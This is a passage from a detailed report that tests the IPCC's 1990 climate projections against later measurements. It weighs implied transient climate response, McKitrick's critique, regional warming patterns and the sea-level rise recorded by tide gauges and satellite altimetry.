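The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. This holds reasonably well if forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature, but it fails when the trend in forcing changes. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing stops growing in 2000. The simulated surface keeps warming for years afterwards because it has not fully responded to the forcing already in place, so ΔT grows while ΔF stays constant, and the implied TCR is too high. The study rejects Scenario C as inconsistent with observations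 but accepts Scenario B, although both came from the same model.

When forcing accelerates, surface warming lags further behind it and the implied TCR comes out too low. Hausfather and colleagues consider this error small for most of the projections, whose forcing grew at no more than 1.3 times the observed rate, but forcing in the 1990 report grew at 1.55 times that rate. Fast growth alone doesn't bias the implied TCR, because in a linear model multiplying the entire forcing history by 1.5 also multiplies the warming by 1.5. The ratio of warming to forcing is distorted only when the growth rate changes. Forcing under Business-as-Usual grows only slightly faster than it did in the 1980s, so the distortion for the 1990 report should be small.

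A larger difficulty is that nobody has measured the actual forcing precisely. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, acknowledged that the right correction is "not totally obvious", because a watt from one influence may warm the surface more than a watt from another and the true forcing remains uncertain, mostly due to aerosols. The supplement to *Updated IPCC-assessed emissions scenarios cannot limit warming to 1.5°C* puts the total aerosol forcing since 1750 at −1.3 ± 0.7 watts per square metre.

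Only the change in aerosol forcing after 1990 affects the test, but a small error in that change has a large effect. If the actual forcing rose by 1.3 W/m² instead of 1.1, the TCR implied by observations falls from 1.9 to 1.6°C, which matches the 1990 report. If it rose by 0.9 W/m², the implied TCR is 2.3°C, and the report's model underestimated the warming for a given forcing by about 30%.

Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, argue for something like the second case. They conclude, with more than 99% confidence by their own estimate, that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3°C, and that aerosol cooling grew stronger between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate. If they are right, forcing grew more slowly in the 1990s than the standard figures show. The 1990 report would then have overestimated forcing and underestimated the climate's response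 to it by more than Hausfather and colleagues found, and the two errors would have cancelled more completely. The range in the Sherwood review gives little support to a sensitivity much above 4°C, so this is still a minority view.

### McKitrick's critique

In January 2020, soon after the study appeared, McKitrick published a long response on climatologist Judith Curry's blog, Climate Etc. He called the study interesting and valuable but concluded that readers could learn nothing from it about the quality of climate models.

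McKitrick began with the plain temperature trends. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s and El Niño warmed the years around 2016, so both made the measured trend steeper, and the projections included neither. When McKitrick removed their effects from one of the five temperature records, the trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, significantly below the 1990 report's projection. The projection was also significantly higher than the unadjusted trends in three of the other four records, so it mostly fails McKitrick's test, although it passed the one used by Hausfather and colleagues.

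An adjustment of 0.05°C per decade over thirty years looks too large. As McKitrick describes it, he regressed temperature on volcanic forcing and an El Niño index alone, with no term for the underlying warming. The eruption came early in the period, when the world was cooler anyway, so such a regression attributes some of the difference between the early and late years to the volcano and removes it. Rahmstorf and colleagues, in the study of 1990 to 2011 described earlier, avoided this by including the trend in the regression. By McKitrick's own test, the adjusted and unadjusted trends also did not differ significantly. He is still right that, on temperature alone, whether the 1990 projection passes depends on the choice of record and statistical method.

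McKitrick's main objection concerned the implied TCR. His tests indicated that the forcing series are nonstationary, meaning that they drift without returning to a fixed level or trend line, while temperatures fluctuate around a trend. Regressing one kind of series on the other can give a result that looks precise by accident, so he regressed the yearly changes in temperature on the yearly changes in forcing instead. The models' implied TCRs still did not differ significantly from the observed ones, but the error margins on the observed TCRs were now so wide that they included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. McKitrick concluded that the data cover too short a period to test a model's TCR.

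Those margins are wide largely because of the new method. A regression on yearly changes treats temperature as a random walk, in which every random rise or fall is permanent. Suppose yearly temperatures scatter by 0.1°C around their trend. The change from one year to the next then varies by about 0.14°C. If none of these changes faded, 27 of them would add up to a typical drift of 0.14 × √27 = 0.73°C. That is more than all the warming since 1990, so the method can't exclude zero. But the heat of an El Niño does fade, usually within a year or two. A reader commented under the post that a random walk makes no physical sense for temperature. McKitrick also thought it more likely that temperatures return to a trend, and he conceded that using yearly changes "wipes out a lot of information".

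The warning about false precision is still fair. Over 27 years, forcing and temperature both follow upward-sloping lines, and any two such lines will fit each other well, so the fit adds hardly any information beyond the ratio of their slopes. Physics worked out independently of these data justifies dividing one slope by the other. The uncertainty in the result should be at least as large as the uncertainty in the temperature trend.

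McKitrick also reported mathematical errors in the study's supplement and mismatches between its text and its computer code, though he doubted that any important result depended on them. He wrote that Hausfather had promised to make any necessary corrections.

### The conflict with Lewis and Curry

McKitrick was partly trying to explain why Hausfather and colleagues seemed to contradict a 2018 paper by Lewis and Curry. Lewis and Curry had divided the warming between the late nineteenth century and the years around 2010 by the change in forcing, and got a TCR of only 1.2 to 1.3°C. They concluded that most current climate models, which had higher values, were too sensitive. McKitrick argued that the results no longer conflict if the error margins are as wide as he thinks they should be.

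The verdict on the 1990 projection depends on which TCR estimate is right. The IPCC's simple model had a TCR of about 4.37 / 2.65 = 1.65°C by the shortcut formula. That is about a quarter too high if the true value is 1.3°C, and slightly too low if it is 1.8°C, the central value in the emissions-scenario supplement.

A TCR of 1.3°C is hard to reconcile with the warming since 1990. Applied to 1.1 watts of forcing, it gives 1.3 × 1.1 / 3.7 = 0.39°C by 2017, so natural causes would have to explain the other 0.18°C of measured warming. McKitrick suggests that a slow internal variation may have sped up warming between the late 1970s and 2008. A natural contribution of 0.18°C is possible, since it is about as large as the 90% margin for natural changes over 21 years in Frame and Stone's control runs. But a natural upswing should eventually reverse, and the world has warmed faster since 2017. Evidence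 beyond the temperature record also suggests a higher sensitivity. Lewis and Curry estimated an equilibrium sensitivity of about 1.6°C, and all three lines of evidence in the Sherwood review are difficult to reconcile with a value below 2°C.

### Rerunning the old model

One can also calculate the temperature by running the 1990 model with its original sensitivity and ocean settings and the actual forcing for each year. This method accounts for how the ocean delays warming, whereas the implied TCR, found by dividing warming by forcing, assumes the delay doesn't matter. It can also include volcanic eruptions.

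Frame and Stone tested this with two model runs, one using only the observed greenhouse gases and one adding other influences. dana1981 considered the greenhouse-gas run the fairest comparison because the 1990 projection also left out other influences, and reported that the run agreed well with an earlier adjustment on Skeptical Science. However, the measured warming had a margin of ±0.20°C, so a wide range of models would have agreed with it.

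Which run is fairer depends on the purpose. The greenhouse-gas run shows how the IPCC's method would have done if the IPCC had projected those gases perfectly. But measured temperatures reflect every influence, including aerosols and the sun, so testing the climate's response requires the total forcing.

The adjustment on Skeptical Science was cruder than a rerun. A reader found that its corrected curve was simply the original curve scaled down, which also altered the temperatures before 1990 and ignored delayed effects. Delayed effects matter in a proper rerun too. By 1990 the IPCC's best-estimate model had warmed by 0.9°C of the 1.4°C that its forcing of 2.45 watts would eventually cause (2.45 / 1.75), so about half a degree was still to come, part of it in the following decades whatever people emitted. The real world probably had less warming still to come, because aerosols offset some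 of the greenhouse forcing. A rerun that replaces the forcing only from 1990 keeps the model's excess delayed warming and makes the old model look warmer than it should. Replacing the forcing from 1765 onward removes that excess.

### Extending the test past 2017

Chen and colleagues extended the temperature half of the comparison to 2020 for the IPCC's 2021 assessment, but their forcing data ended in 2017. They expressed medium confidence that past projections of global temperature agree with later observations, noting that the studies agreed with each other but the evidence was limited.

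RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* gives a measured trend of 0.23°C per decade from 1984 to 2025, against 0.29 in Hansen's Scenario B and 0.15 in his Scenario C. Scenario B's overshoot has fallen to about 26%, though the earlier starting year may account for some of the improvement. McKitrick had noted that only Scenario C, with no growth in forcing after 2000, matched the adjusted observations, but by 2025 the measured trend was slightly closer to B. RealClimate's *Comparison Update 2024* (2025) calls the match with Scenario B "striking" but concedes that the scenario had too much growth in CFCs and methane, so the match again owes something to luck.

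Simple arithmetic suggests that an update to 2025 would probably find a lower implied TCR for the 1990 report than for the observations. Between 1990 and 2025 the report's best-estimate curve rises by 0.93°C and its forcing by 2.14 watts, which gives an implied TCR of 1.6°C, the same as before. NASA's fitted line rises by 0.83°C. If the actual forcing kept growing at its earlier rate of about 0.4 watts per decade, it rose by 1.4 watts, which gives an observed implied TCR of 2.2°C. The observed figure would match the report's 1.6°C only if forcing had grown by 0.8 watts in the eight years after 2017, about two and a half times as fast as before.

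Falling aerosol pollution has made forcing grow faster, but probably not by that much. Some of the recent warming may also be temporary. In a December 2025 article for Skeptical Science, Hausfather estimated that the world had warmed at about 0.4°C per decade over the previous fifteen years, and thought natural variability had probably contributed. Unless much of that warming reverses, an updated test will show that the projection overestimated warming by less than the test ending in 2017 found, and will show more clearly that the model's response to forcing was too weak.

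## Did the predicted pattern of warming across regions appear?

The predicted pattern appeared on the largest scale. As the 1990 report projected, land has warmed faster than the ocean, the Arctic has warmed fastest, and the Southern Ocean and the northern North Atlantic have lagged behind. The report's figures for five smaller regions were less accurate. Warming has been within the projected range in three of them, and at or below the bottom of the range in the other two.

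### Land, the Arctic and the slow oceans

*Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter by Chen and colleagues in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, reports that land warmed by 1.53°C between 1850–1900 and 2006–2015, while the whole globe warmed by 0.87°C. Newer data elsewhere in the assessment show warming of 1.59°C over land and 0.88°C over the ocean by 2011–2020. Land has warmed much more than the ocean, but more than half of the global warming up to 2006–2015 came before 1990, so these figures only partly test a projection made that year.

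The IPCC predicted that winter warming in high northern latitudes would be 50 to 100% greater than the global average. Snow and sea ice reflect sunlight, so the surface absorbs more of it as they retreat, and thinner ice lets more of the ocean's heat reach the winter air. In summer, the models showed less warming over sea ice than the global average. Mitchell and colleagues explained that melting ice holds the surface near 0°C, and where the ice disappears, the water takes months to warm.

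The Arctic has warmed by more than the IPCC predicted. A later IPCC assessment found that Arctic air had probably warmed at more than double the global rate over the previous two decades. Mika Rantanen and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the area north of the Arctic Circle had warmed nearly four times as fast as the globe since 1979. Both figures are annual averages, and the gap is larger in winter. The 1990 summary's prediction was for the "high northern latitudes", a larger area than the Arctic, which explains some of the difference, but the prediction was probably too low. As predicted, the warming has been strongest in autumn and winter and weakest in summer.

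The IPCC expected the least warming around Antarctica and in the northern North Atlantic, where water mixes down to several kilometres and spreads the extra heat through a much larger volume. In most of the ocean, little of the extra heat gets below about 500 metres in the short term, so the surface warms fairly quickly.

The IPCC found no significant trend in Antarctic sea-ice extent from 1979 to 2018, while Arctic sea ice in September shrank by about 13% per decade. Antarctic ice has since declined sharply, with a record low in the winter of 2023, so the delay in warming there may be ending. An area of the North Atlantic south of Greenland has cooled slightly since about 1900. One likely cause is a weakening of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The IPCC has medium confidence that this circulation weakened. According to Bretherton and colleagues,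 the North Atlantic in Washington and Meehl's 1989 simulation cooled for a time as the overturning weakened, though the modellers warned that the pattern came from a single five-year period and might not last.

### A map drawn in 1989

The most direct test of the pattern used the 1989 simulation by Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan that the IPCC had compared with its simple model. They mapped the warming in years 61 to 70, when carbon dioxide had nearly doubled. In the simulation, the continents warmed faster than the oceans, and the far north warmed most. Warming had a clear minimum near 60°S and another in the northwestern North Atlantic.

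Almost thirty years later, Stouffer and Manabe (2017), in *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, compared the model's projections with observations. The Independent reported that they used the measured change between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015 and had not expected the model to be so accurate, calling the agreement "quite surprising". In 2021, the IPCC cited the paper as evidence that the model had realistically projected the surface pattern and the changes at different heights in the atmosphere and depths in the ocean.

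Their surprise is understandable, given the model's coarse ocean grid and large artificial adjustments. Stouffer and Manabe were also evaluating their own model, and comparing maps takes more judgement than comparing numbers. But the Southern Ocean result is hard to dismiss, because other models of the time got it wrong. Models with a shallow, motionless ocean showed strong warming around Antarctica, as did the model that Hansen's group used in 1988, which had fixed ocean currents and warmed about as much in the far south as in the far north. In the models whose currents could respond, the Southern Ocean warmed more slowly than other regions, as it has so far in observations.

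The prediction that land would warm faster than the sea was much safer. Bretherton and colleagues noted that Northern Hemisphere temperature trends over the previous twenty years already resembled some of the simulated patterns.

The broad pattern of warming matched the projections, but not in every ocean basin. Even the much more detailed models of the 2010s simulated too much warming in the Southern Ocean and the eastern tropical Pacific over recent decades. The observed pattern seems to have slowed the rise in global average temperature somewhat.

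### Why the pattern depends less on emissions

The 1990 report got the growth in forcing wrong by about half, which complicates every test of its global temperature projection. The pattern of warming largely avoids this problem. To a good approximation,

ΔT(region) = p × ΔT(global)

where p is a ratio that depends on how the atmosphere, ocean and ice respond. Suppose p is 2 for the Arctic. If the world warms by 1.0°C, the Arctic warms by 2.0°C, and if lower emissions reduce the global figure to 0.7°C, the Arctic warms by 1.4°C. The ratio is 2 in both cases. This is why a simulation with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year could be compared with a world in which it was rising by about 0.5% a year.

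For the same reason, the pattern gives little information about climate sensitivity. Two models with sensitivities of 1.5 and 4.5°C could have identical maps of p, so a correct map would not help anyone choose between them. Comparing the map with observations tests whether a model moves heat around correctly, which the global average hardly tests.

The regional pattern of warming isn't completely independent of the total. Greenhouse gases spread fairly evenly around the globe, so errors in their total mostly cancel in the ratio of regional to global warming. But sulphur pollution cools the climate most near the industrial regions that emit it, so a different history of aerosols changes the pattern as well as the total. The ratio for the Southern Ocean will also rise over time as its deep water warms.

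The vertical pattern can also help identify the cause of the warming. Mitchell and colleagues gave their highest rating, five stars for virtual certainty, to the prediction that the lower atmosphere would warm while the stratosphere cooled. A brighter sun would have warmed both. The IPCC now counts the cooling of the upper atmosphere as a confirmed prediction, although ozone loss caused part of it. It also lists nights warming faster than days, but this was not a firm forecast in 1990. Mitchell and colleagues thought a smaller difference between day and night temperatures was physically plausible but "far from certain". Few models simulated day and night separately, and those that did disagreed in many places.

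### The five regions

Governments had asked for something more local, and Working Group I's brief included estimates for five regions of a few million square kilometres each. The usual models could not supply them directly, because the simulations with gradually rising greenhouse gases had grids that were too coarse. Mitchell and colleagues turned to three finer-grained models that had been run to equilibrium with doubled carbon dioxide. These models warmed too much by the IPCC's reckoning, so the authors scaled each one to match a global warming of 1.8°C by 2030:

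regional estimate = regional warming in the model × 1.8 / the model's climate sensitivity

If a model with a sensitivity of 4°C warmed by 6°C in some region, the estimate for that region was 6 × 1.8 / 4, or 2.7°C. Readers were to subtract 30% from this figure for the low estimate of global warming, or add 50% for the high estimate.

Like the 1.8°C, these figures are measured from pre-industrial times, and half of the modelled warming came before 1990. The third column of the table therefore gives a rough rate, calculated by halving the lowest and highest seasonal figures and dividing by four decades. The last column gives the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which used five temperature datasets and extended their 1990–2020 trends to 2030.

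| Region | Projected warming by 2030 since pre-industrial times (°C) | Rough rate for 1990–2030 (°C per decade) | Measured trend against the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central North America | 2–4 in winter, 2–3 in summer | 0.25–0.50 | at or below |
| Southern Asia | 1–2 all year | 0.13–0.25 | within |
| Sahel | 1–2 | 0.13–0.25 | within |
| Southern Europe | about 2 in winter, 2–3 in summer | 0.25–0.38 | within |
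| Australia | about 2 in winter, 1–2 in summer | 0.13–0.25 | at or below |

For the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the summary for policymakers gives 1 to 3°C instead. None of the three models exceeded 2°C there, so the wider range is probably a mistake.

The IPCC's comparison follows a method by Michael Grose of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with Risbey and Whetton. In *Regional temperature this century*, they used one dataset and about 25 years of measurements. They found that warming in the Sahel, southern Asia and southern Europe was near the middle of the projected ranges, while warming in central North America and Australia was below the ranges. Adding five more years of data and four more datasets changes the result for central North America and Australia only from "below" to "at or below". Warming in both regions is within the range for the IPCC's low estimate,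 which is reduced by 30%.

The IPCC predicted in 1990 that southern Europe and central North America would warm more than the world as a whole. Southern Europe has done so, but there is little support so far for the prediction about central North America. The projected range there starts only slightly above the global figure of 1.8°C, and the observed trend is at or below that range.

### Why two regions fell short

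The IPCC considers the lower-than-projected regional warming consistent with forcing having grown less than projected. Weaker forcing can explain only part of the shortfall, because it should have reduced warming in all five regions by about the same proportion, and three of them warmed about as much as projected. The global projection behind the regional estimates was also close, implying 0.23°C per decade after 1990, compared with a measured 0.22°C up to 2020.

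Grose puts more weight on natural variability, which is much larger in a single region than across the globe. If a region's yearly temperatures scatter by 0.5°C around their trend, five times the global figure, the usual margin of error on a thirty-year trend is about 0.2°C per decade, as large as most of the projected trends. Some places, which climatologists call "warming holes", can even cool for decades while the world warms. In the measured record, between 13% and 74% of the Earth's surface has had a cooling trend over 25 years, depending on the period.

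Both of the low regions had such holes, a well-known one in the southeastern United States in the second half of the 20th century and a more recent one in parts of northern Australia. Grose's team examined 33 newer climate models and found that more than a quarter simulated cooling in parts of Australia, the Americas and Eurasia over the 25 years after 1990. Deser, Guo and Lehner (2017) similarly traced cooling over North America and Eurasia during the global slowdown in warming after 1998 to chance variations in the winds and to the tropical Pacific. They warned that a model can reproduce the global slowdown without its regional pattern.

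But variability is too easy an explanation, because it can account for almost any miss over 25 or 30 years. It could equally have contributed to the matches in the other three regions. The errors might also lie in the models. Stouffer's simulation had warmed about 15% more north of 30°S than over the whole globe, because the Southern Ocean warmed slowly and lowered the global average. Mitchell and colleagues knew this but left it out of the regional estimates. Including it would have raised most of them by 15% and made the miss in central North America larger.

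In *How reliable are climate projections?*, a summary for the Australian research programme that supported the study, Pearce (2016) concluded that most of the early regional projections were "proving to be reliable". Grose was more careful, writing that the comparison was not a formal evaluation and that 25 years is too short to assess climate trends properly. Grose's reading is better, because a comparison of five regions with wide projected ranges and noisy temperatures can show little more than that the estimates weren't badly wrong.

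The 1990 report stated that "confidence in these regional estimates is low", and Mitchell and colleagues admitted that some of their assumptions were hard to justify on rigorous scientific grounds. Three results were within the range and two were near its lower edge, which is, if anything, slightly better than the warning suggested.

### Rainfall

The report was even less confident about rain and soil moisture. By 2030, it projected 5 to 10% less summer rain in central North America and 5 to 15% less in southern Europe, but 5 to 15% more in southern Asia and around 10% more in Australia. For the Sahel it projected a marginal average increase, with some areas getting wetter and others drier. Grose and the IPCC tested only the temperature projections.

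Grose links the recent cooling in northern Australia, where most of the rain falls in summer, to increasing cloud and rain. The increase in rain agrees in direction with the 1990 projection and may be one reason why the temperature projection for Australia has been too high.

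## How does the sea-level projection compare with the measured rise?

Global sea level rose by about 11.5 cm between 1990 and 2025. For the same years, the 1990 report's Business-as-Usual (Scenario A) curves imply a rise of about 15 cm as the best estimate and about 7 cm as the low estimate. The measured rise was about three-quarters of the best estimate, and slightly closer to it than to the low estimate. The report's best-known figure, 6 cm per decade, makes the projection seem considerably less accurate because it is an average over a century in which the projected rise speeds up.

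### The projected curves

The IPCC's chapter on sea level, by Richard Warrick and Johannes Oerlemans, gives these values for the Business-as-Usual scenario. The last column is calculated from the best estimates, with 1990 as the starting point.

| Year | Low (cm) | Best (cm) | High (cm) | Best-estimate rate since the previous date (cm per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8 | 18 | 29 | 4.5 |
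| 2070 | 21 | 44 | 71 | 6.5 |
| 2100 | 31 | about 65 | 110 | 7 |

From 1990 to 2100, the low, best and high curves rise by an average of 2.8, 5.9 and 10 cm per decade, which the summary for policymakers rounded to 6 cm (range 3 to 10 cm). But a smooth curve through the best estimates rises at about 3.5 cm per decade in 1990 and doesn't reach 6 cm per decade until around 2040. Satellites have measured a rise of 3.4 cm per decade since 1993. This is more than 40% below the 6 cm average projected to 2100, but only about a quarter below the curve's average of 4.5 cm per decade for 1990 to 2030.

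The best estimates for 2070 under Scenarios B, C and D are 27 to 33 cm, about a third less than under Business-as-Usual. The three curves stay close together until the middle of the century. Warrick and Oerlemans explained that, with low emissions, the rise depends more on climate sensitivity and on the forcing up to 1990 than on forcing added later.

Sea level responds to forcing even more slowly than air temperature does. In one of the IPCC's calculations, forcing follows Business-as-Usual until 2030 and then stops growing, yet the projected sea-level rise still increases from 18 cm by 2030 to 41 cm by 2100. Emission cuts therefore take a long time to have a noticeable effect on sea level.

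The sea-level range is wider than the temperature range. By 2030 the low value is about 55% below the best estimate and the high value about 60% above it, whereas the temperature range runs from 30% below to 50% above. According to the chapter, the three curves combine climate sensitivities of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5°C with low, middling or high assumptions about each source of water, although the IPCC's annex describes them only by sensitivity. The low curve would come true only if climate sensitivity were low and the glaciers and ice sheets also responded weakly. An outcome near either edge was therefore less likely than if only one factor had varied.

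### 1985 or 1990?

The chapter is unclear about the starting year for its projected rise. A table of the separate contributions gives totals of 8.7, 18.3 and 28.9 cm by 2030, and its heading gives the period as 1985 to 2030. The text gives the same figures, rounded, as the rise compared with "today", and the charts are labelled 1990 to 2100. The summary for policymakers also counts from 1990, but gives a higher best estimate for 2030 of "about 20cm".

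The different versions imply noticeably different rates:

- 18.3 cm in the 45 years from 1985 is 4.1 cm per decade.
- 18.3 cm in the 40 years from 1990 is 4.6 cm per decade.
- 20 cm in the 40 years from 1990 is 5 cm per decade.

A start in 1985 is plausible because the emission scenarios also began that year, but later readers mostly assumed 1990. The IPCC's *The Scientific Basis*, part of its 2001 assessment, gave its own results relative to 1990 because the earlier reports "used 1990 as their base date". The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) repeated the range of 8 to 29 cm by 2030 without naming a starting year. It is therefore safest to calculate the comparison from both 1985 and 1990.

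### What tide gauges could show in 1990

A tide gauge measures the height of the water against a fixed mark on land, so it also records any movement of the land. Parts of Scandinavia are still rising after losing the weight of their ice-age glaciers, so the sea there appears to be falling by up to a metre per century. Elsewhere the ground sinks because people pump out water or oil, which makes the sea appear to rise faster than it does.

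In 1990 the international databank of tide-gauge records covered about 1,300 stations, but only 420 had usable records of twenty years or more. An accurate trend from a single gauge requires 15 to 20 years of data. Most of the good records came from northern Europe, North America and Japan. Some researchers corrected for land movement with geological evidence, such as old shells and peat, or with a model of the Earth's interior. Others averaged many stations and hoped that the movements would cancel out.

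These choices had a large effect on estimates of the past rise. Most were between 1 and 2 mm a year, but Peltier and Tushingham got 2.4 ± 0.9 mm for 1920–1970, and as little as 0.7 mm when they applied the same method to other fifty-year periods. Warrick and Oerlemans settled on 1 to 2 mm a year for the previous century and found no firm evidence that the rise had sped up during that time.

Tide gauges alone would allow only a poor test of the projection today. All the studies used the same databank, so they could all have been wrong in the same direction.

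### How a satellite measures the sea

The French-American satellite TOPEX/Poseidon was launched in August 1992, and its successors have continued the record without a gap. Each carries a radar altimeter, which sends pulses straight down and times the echo:

sea-surface height = height of the orbit − (speed of light × travel time) / 2

The satellite orbits at about 1,336 km, and sea level changes by about 3 mm a year, which is far too small for a single pulse to measure accurately. Water vapour and charged particles slow the signal, waves distort the echo, and tides raise and lower the surface, so analysts must correct for each. They can then average hundreds of thousands of measurements, because the satellite repeats its tracks every ten days and covers nearly all of the ice-free ocean.

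Altimetry avoids the main problem of tide gauges because it measures height from the centre of the Earth rather than from the coast. It still needs a small correction because rock deep in the Earth is flowing back towards the regions that ice sheets once pressed down, which makes the ocean floor sink slightly on average. This enlarges the ocean basins, so the sea surface rises less than it would if they were rigid. Carbon Brief's *How climate change is accelerating sea level rise* adds 0.3 mm a year to satellite data to correct for this.

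Over 32 years the correction comes to about 1 cm, nearly a tenth of the measured rise. A test of the 1990 report should include it, because the projection counted the expansion of seawater and the water added to the ocean but did not allow for a sinking sea floor. People on the coast are affected by the uncorrected rise plus the effect of any local land movement. The 1990 report warned that local rise could differ greatly from the global figure, and cited an ocean simulation in which some regions departed from the average by as much as a factor of two.

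### The drift in the first satellite

For about twenty years the satellite record looked almost like a straight line, and at times the rise seemed to be slowing. A steady or slowing rise would have been evidence against the 1990 report's Business-as-Usual projections, which all show sea-level rise accelerating.

Part of the reason was that TOPEX/Poseidon's original altimeter drifted, which overstated sea-level rise by about 1 to 1.5 mm a year during the first six years. The altimeter was aging, and operators switched to the backup in early 1999. Christopher Watson and colleagues identified the drift in 2015 by comparing the satellite heights with tide gauges, using GPS to allow for land movement. Removing it lowered the average rate from 1993 to mid-2014 from about 3.2 mm a year to between 2.6 and 2.9.

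The total error was less than a centimetre, but it came at the start of the record, where too high a rate makes a later increase hard to see. Removing the drift reduced the total measured rise, which moved it further from the 1990 best estimate. It also revealed an acceleration, so the shape of the measured curve is now closer to the projected one.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect. It cooled the upper ocean in 1991 and 1992, just before the satellite record began, so the water contracted. As the ocean recovered, sea level rose a little faster than it otherwise would have. John Fasullo and colleagues argued in 2016 that this recovery had also masked the acceleration.

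In 2018 Steven Nerem and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for the volcano, El Niño and instrument drift, sea-level rise was accelerating by 0.084 ± 0.025 mm/year². The smooth curve through the IPCC's best estimates for 2030 and 2070 accelerates by about 0.05 mm/year². Sea-level rise has therefore probably accelerated at least as much as the report projected, though from a lower starting rate.

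### How fast the sea is rising now

*Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, by Nauels, Möller and colleagues, quotes three rates from the latest yearly update by Forster and colleagues.

| Period | Average rise (mm a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–2025 | 1.85 | 1.44–2.26 |
| 1993–2025 | 3.40 | 3.26–3.54 |
| 2018–2025 | 3.84 | 3.01–4.67 |

The last two rates alone don't prove an acceleration, because the range for the years since 2018 includes the longer-term rate. El Niño can raise global sea level by about a centimetre for a year or so, partly because more rain falls on the ocean and less on land, and this can greatly affect a rate measured over only a few years. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the rise from 2015 to 2025 at about 3.5 cm, or 3.5 mm a year, for a decade that began with a very strong El Niño.

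The contrast with the earlier twentieth century is much clearer. At an average of 1.85 mm a year, sea level rose about 23 cm from 1901 to 2025. Of that, 10.9 cm came in the satellite era, which began in 1993, leaving 12 cm for the 92 years before it, or 1.3 mm a year. Sea level has risen about two and a half times as fast since 1993 as it did before. In 1990 the IPCC saw no acceleration in the record, but it correctly projected one from physical reasoning.

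Climate.us' *Highlights from 'State of the Climate in 2025'* (2026) puts the total rise from 1993 to 2025 at about 111 mm, with 2025 the fourteenth record year in a row. The trend of 3.40 mm a year gives a similar total, 109 mm.

### The comparison

The satellite record starts in 1993, three years into the projection. If the sea rose by about 2 mm a year before then, it rose by 0.6 cm between 1990 and 1993, which brings the total since 1990 to about 11.5 cm. Counting from 1985 adds another centimetre. The cooling after the Pinatubo eruption makes the early part of the rise uncertain by only about half a centimetre.

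The projected values in the next table come from smooth curves through the IPCC's figures for 2030 and 2070. One set of curves starts in 1990 and the other in 1985.

| Comparison | Low | Best | High | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 1993–2025, curve starting in 1990 (cm per decade) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Rate 1993–2025, curve starting in 1985 (cm per decade) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
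| Total 1990–2025, curve starting in 1990 (cm) | 6.7 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 11.5 |
| Total 1985–2025, curve starting in 1985 (cm) | 7.5 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 12.5 |

The measured rise is between 75 and 83% of the best estimate in every row. The starting year makes some difference, but the best estimate was too high in each case. The measured rise lies about six-tenths of the way from the low estimate to the best one.

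Random variation can't account for the gap in sea level, unlike the gap in temperature. The range for the measured rate since 1993 is ±0.14 mm a year, while the best-estimate curves are 0.7 to 1.1 mm a year above the measured rate. Sea level varies little from year to year compared with its trend, so thirty years of data provide a more precise test of this projection than of the warming projection.

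Most of the gap between the projected and measured rise opened early. In 2024 Benjamin Hamlington and colleagues estimated that the measured rate had increased from about 2.1 mm a year in 1993 to 4.5 mm a year in 2023. In the best-estimate curves, the rate increases from about 3.5 to about 5 mm a year over the same period, so on these figures the difference shrank from roughly 1.4 to 0.5 mm a year. Forster's average of 3.84 mm a year since 2018 suggests that the difference has shrunk less than that, although the upper end of its range is compatible with Hamlington's figure.

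The rise in sea level will almost certainly not reach the best estimate of 18 cm by 2030. Measured from 1990, the sea would have to rise another 6.8 cm in five years, or nearly 14 mm a year, about three and a half times the recent rate. Measured from 1985, it would have to rise nearly 12 mm a year. Reaching the summary's figure of 20 cm would require 17 mm a year. At the rate since 2018, the rise since 1990 will be about 13.5 cm in 2030 and will reach 18 cm around 2040, about a decade late. It has already passed the low estimate of 8 cm for 2030.

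### How much of the shortfall comes from lower forcing?

Nobody seems to have tested the 1990 report's sea-level projection using the actual forcing, as Hausfather and colleagues did for temperature. Comparisons with measurements usually keep the forcing that the projections assumed, and many concern later reports. For instance, CSIRO's *Sea-level projections* shows that measurements since 1990 were near the upper limit of the IPCC's 2001 projections, which were much lower than those of 1990.

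A rough calculation is possible, though. Over a few decades, the sea rises at a rate that is approximately proportional to how much the world has warmed since pre-industrial times:

rate of rise = a × T

A warmer surface sends more heat into the ocean and melts more ice each year, so T is the total warming, not just the warming since 1990. In the IPCC's best-estimate model, T rises from 0.9°C in 1990 to about 1.8°C in 2025 and averages about 1.35°C. The projected rise of 15.3 cm in 35 years is 4.4 mm a year, so a is about 3.2 mm a year per degree. Stefan Rahmstorf fitted the same kind of rule to measurements from 1880 to 2001 and got 3.4, so the value implied by the 1990 report is at least reasonable.

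If the IPCC's only error was to assume too much forcing after 1990, that error accounts for roughly two-fifths of the 3.8 cm shortfall. Business-as-Usual forcing averages about 3.5 watts per square metre between 1990 and 2025. With the actual growth of about 0.4 watts per square metre per decade, the average would be about 3.15, or 10% less. If temperature follows forcing, the projected sea-level rise also falls by 10%, from 15.3 to about 13.7 cm.

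The rule may slightly understate the effect. It gives a sea-level rise by 2070 about a fifth lower under Scenario B than under Business-as-Usual, compared with a quarter lower in the IPCC's model (33 cm against 44 cm). Even so, the excess forcing after 1990 can hardly explain more than half of the gap, because much of the early rise was a delayed response to earlier warming.

Using measured temperatures in the rule removes almost all of the shortfall. Relative to 1850–1900, the world had warmed by about 0.57°C in the late 1980s and about 1.37°C by 2025, an average of 0.97°C. The rule then gives 3.2 × 0.97 × 35 = 109 mm, or about 11 cm, compared with a measured rise of 11.5 cm. The model counts warming from 1765, so if the world had already warmed by 0.1°C before 1850–1900, the result would be 12 cm.

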